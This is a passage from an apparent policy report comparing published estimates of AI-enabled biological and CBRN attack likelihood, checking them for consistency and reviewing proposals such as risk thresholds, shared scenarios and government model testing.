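Real disagreement is easier to see within a single study, where everyone answers the same question. In FRI's survey about the laboratory trial, the middle half of forecasts put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%. Over two years, that is 0.01% to 2%, or scores 1 to 3. Righetti's reviewers read the same draft and used the same calculator, but for several inputs one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's, a disagreement that better definitions wouldn't resolve.

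Other differences come from what information each group can access. FRI's experts made their forecasts before a test showed that OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists. Developers can run such tests on models without safeguards and can see how customers use their models. Intelligence agencies know more about who is seeking weapons. Outside researchers have neither advantage, and Righetti says his evidence was weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether their pathogen would work.

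Governments can lack access too. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, warned that a government without its own benchmarks has to take claims about AI's abilities "on faith rather than measurement".

Combining evidence on capability and intent matters because their effects multiply. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the share of science graduates who could make a virus rises from 1% to 10%. They stay below 33,000 if, instead, the share who would try rises to one in a million. If both shares rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer that measured only capability and an agency that tracked only intent could each report a modest increase and miss most of the danger.

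### Do any of the estimates conflict?

Estimates of two different events can contradict each other if one event is a case of the other. For example, a flood in London can't be more likely than a flood in England.

Righetti's baseline allows a test of this kind. He gives a 95% chance that an epidemic started by a small group would kill at least 100,000 people, which puts his yearly chance of one that large at about 0.14%. FRI's later survey should give a higher figure, because its question covered such epidemics as well as attacks by states and larger groups, accidents, and outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The median after the trial, 0.2%, is higher, but it leaves only 0.06 percentage points for everything else. The 15 forecasters who had been most accurate about the trial gave 0.10%, which is too low to be consistent with Righetti's estimate.

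Those two central estimates conflict, but the conflict is small compared with the uncertainty, since Righetti's 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. The conflict would disappear if he replaced his 0.15% with his reviewers' 0.1%.

No outside figure in the table contradicts the register. An estimate would contradict its 1% to 5% for larger-scale CBRN attacks if it put the chance of any such attack worldwide, with the same minimum harm, below 1% over two years. FRI's 0.6% doesn't do that, because it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks and any outbreak that kills fewer than 100,000 people. DHS's statement that AI and weak security rules "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous outcomes is even harder to contradict, because it is compatible with every number in the table.

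Agreement between figures can also mislead. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. That converts to 24% over two years, which is within the register's 5% to 25% range for smaller-scale attacks. But he doesn't mention a minimum death toll or location for the attack in the survey, so the match may be a coincidence. His own results are similar to FRI's, but the two aren't fully independent. He used FRI's 2025 survey as evidence for several inputs, and FRI recommended his five superforecasters because they had given good answers in it.

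### Proposals to link the assessments

Several researchers want developers to move from capability thresholds to risk thresholds, which would set the acceptable likelihood and severity of a harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks to connect a model's abilities, its safeguards and the wider threat to a probability of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes nine risk models that SaferAI built for a similar purpose. A risk threshold could cover the same event and period as an entry in a government's risk register.

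*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 0% on two criteria: stating the risk it would tolerate as a numerical probability and severity, and consulting the public or regulators about that level.

Using shared scenarios would be a more modest first step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats earlier advice to start with a few defined scenarios, because nobody can model every possible attack. It adds that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. The Australian researchers writing in The Strategist have offered their threat definitions, stress-test scenarios and method to regulators and security agencies, which could repeat the assessment with secret information.

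The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is already partly aligned with the national risk register. It scores reasonable worst-case scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood over five years and for impact, much as the register does, and some of its risks match register entries. Officials could run a specialist AI assessment alongside the national one in the same way, without merging the two.

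Publishing AI assumptions would also take little new work in Britain, because risk owners already have to consider AI when they assess an attack. For each group of attacks, the government could publish a sentence on which AI systems it assumes attackers can use and whether it assumes they can get around the safeguards. Outside forecasters could then base their forecasts on the same assumptions. Officials could also invite people who test AI models or forecast their misuse to join the expert panels that review the scores. This would not require a new body, since the panels already include members from industry, local organisations, charities and academia, according to the UK Government.

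American proposals focus on exchanging information. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends stronger information flows from developers to government, contingency plans for AI risk scenarios and regular reports to Congress. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to lead on AI risks across federal agencies. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, also argues for structures to share intelligence with developers, which would help them judge whether real attackers want the kind of help their models can give.

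Common tests would make developers' findings easier to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. It suggests that government-run tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories. Under the framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

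None of these proposals would put the register, developers' findings and independent forecasts on a single scale. Each would either connect at most two of them or give assessors information they could use.

### Secrecy, precision and independence

The need for secrecy is a strong reason not to publish every step of a scenario, and exchanging intelligence with companies creates more chances for a leak. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a scenario's minimum harm, place, period and assumption about AI. And if a government uses a secret estimate to justify a public policy, outsiders cannot check whether the estimate supports the policy.

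A common scale could also make weak numbers look more reliable than they are. "3.0% over two years" looks as precise as a flood forecast, although it is a median opinion about a hypothetical AI system. A 2013 report on environmental decisions, cited by the National Academies, advises using scenarios when little or nothing is known about an event's likelihood or impact. Some of the terrorism researchers whom Righetti cites prefer "semi-quantitative" assessments, which combine numbers with written analysis. Both approaches are compatible with shared scenarios, but they count against asking every organisation for a single percentage.

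The organisations also make different decisions. Jarvis told Parliament that officials review the register's risks to ensure its scenarios are the most suitable for emergency preparedness. A hospital planner needs to know the total risk from all causes, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk that the model adds. Both could use the same attack scenario to estimate the risk they need, but a single score would hide the difference between total and added risk.

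Closer cooperation could also make the estimates less independent. If officials published a likelihood for AI-assisted biological attacks, outside experts might move their forecasts towards it, and their agreement would then be very little evidence that the estimate was right. Righetti acknowledged this trade-off in his own review, where he gave participants more information at the risk of anchoring them to his figures. Organisations could reduce the problem by agreeing on the scenario, recording their estimates separately and only then comparing them.
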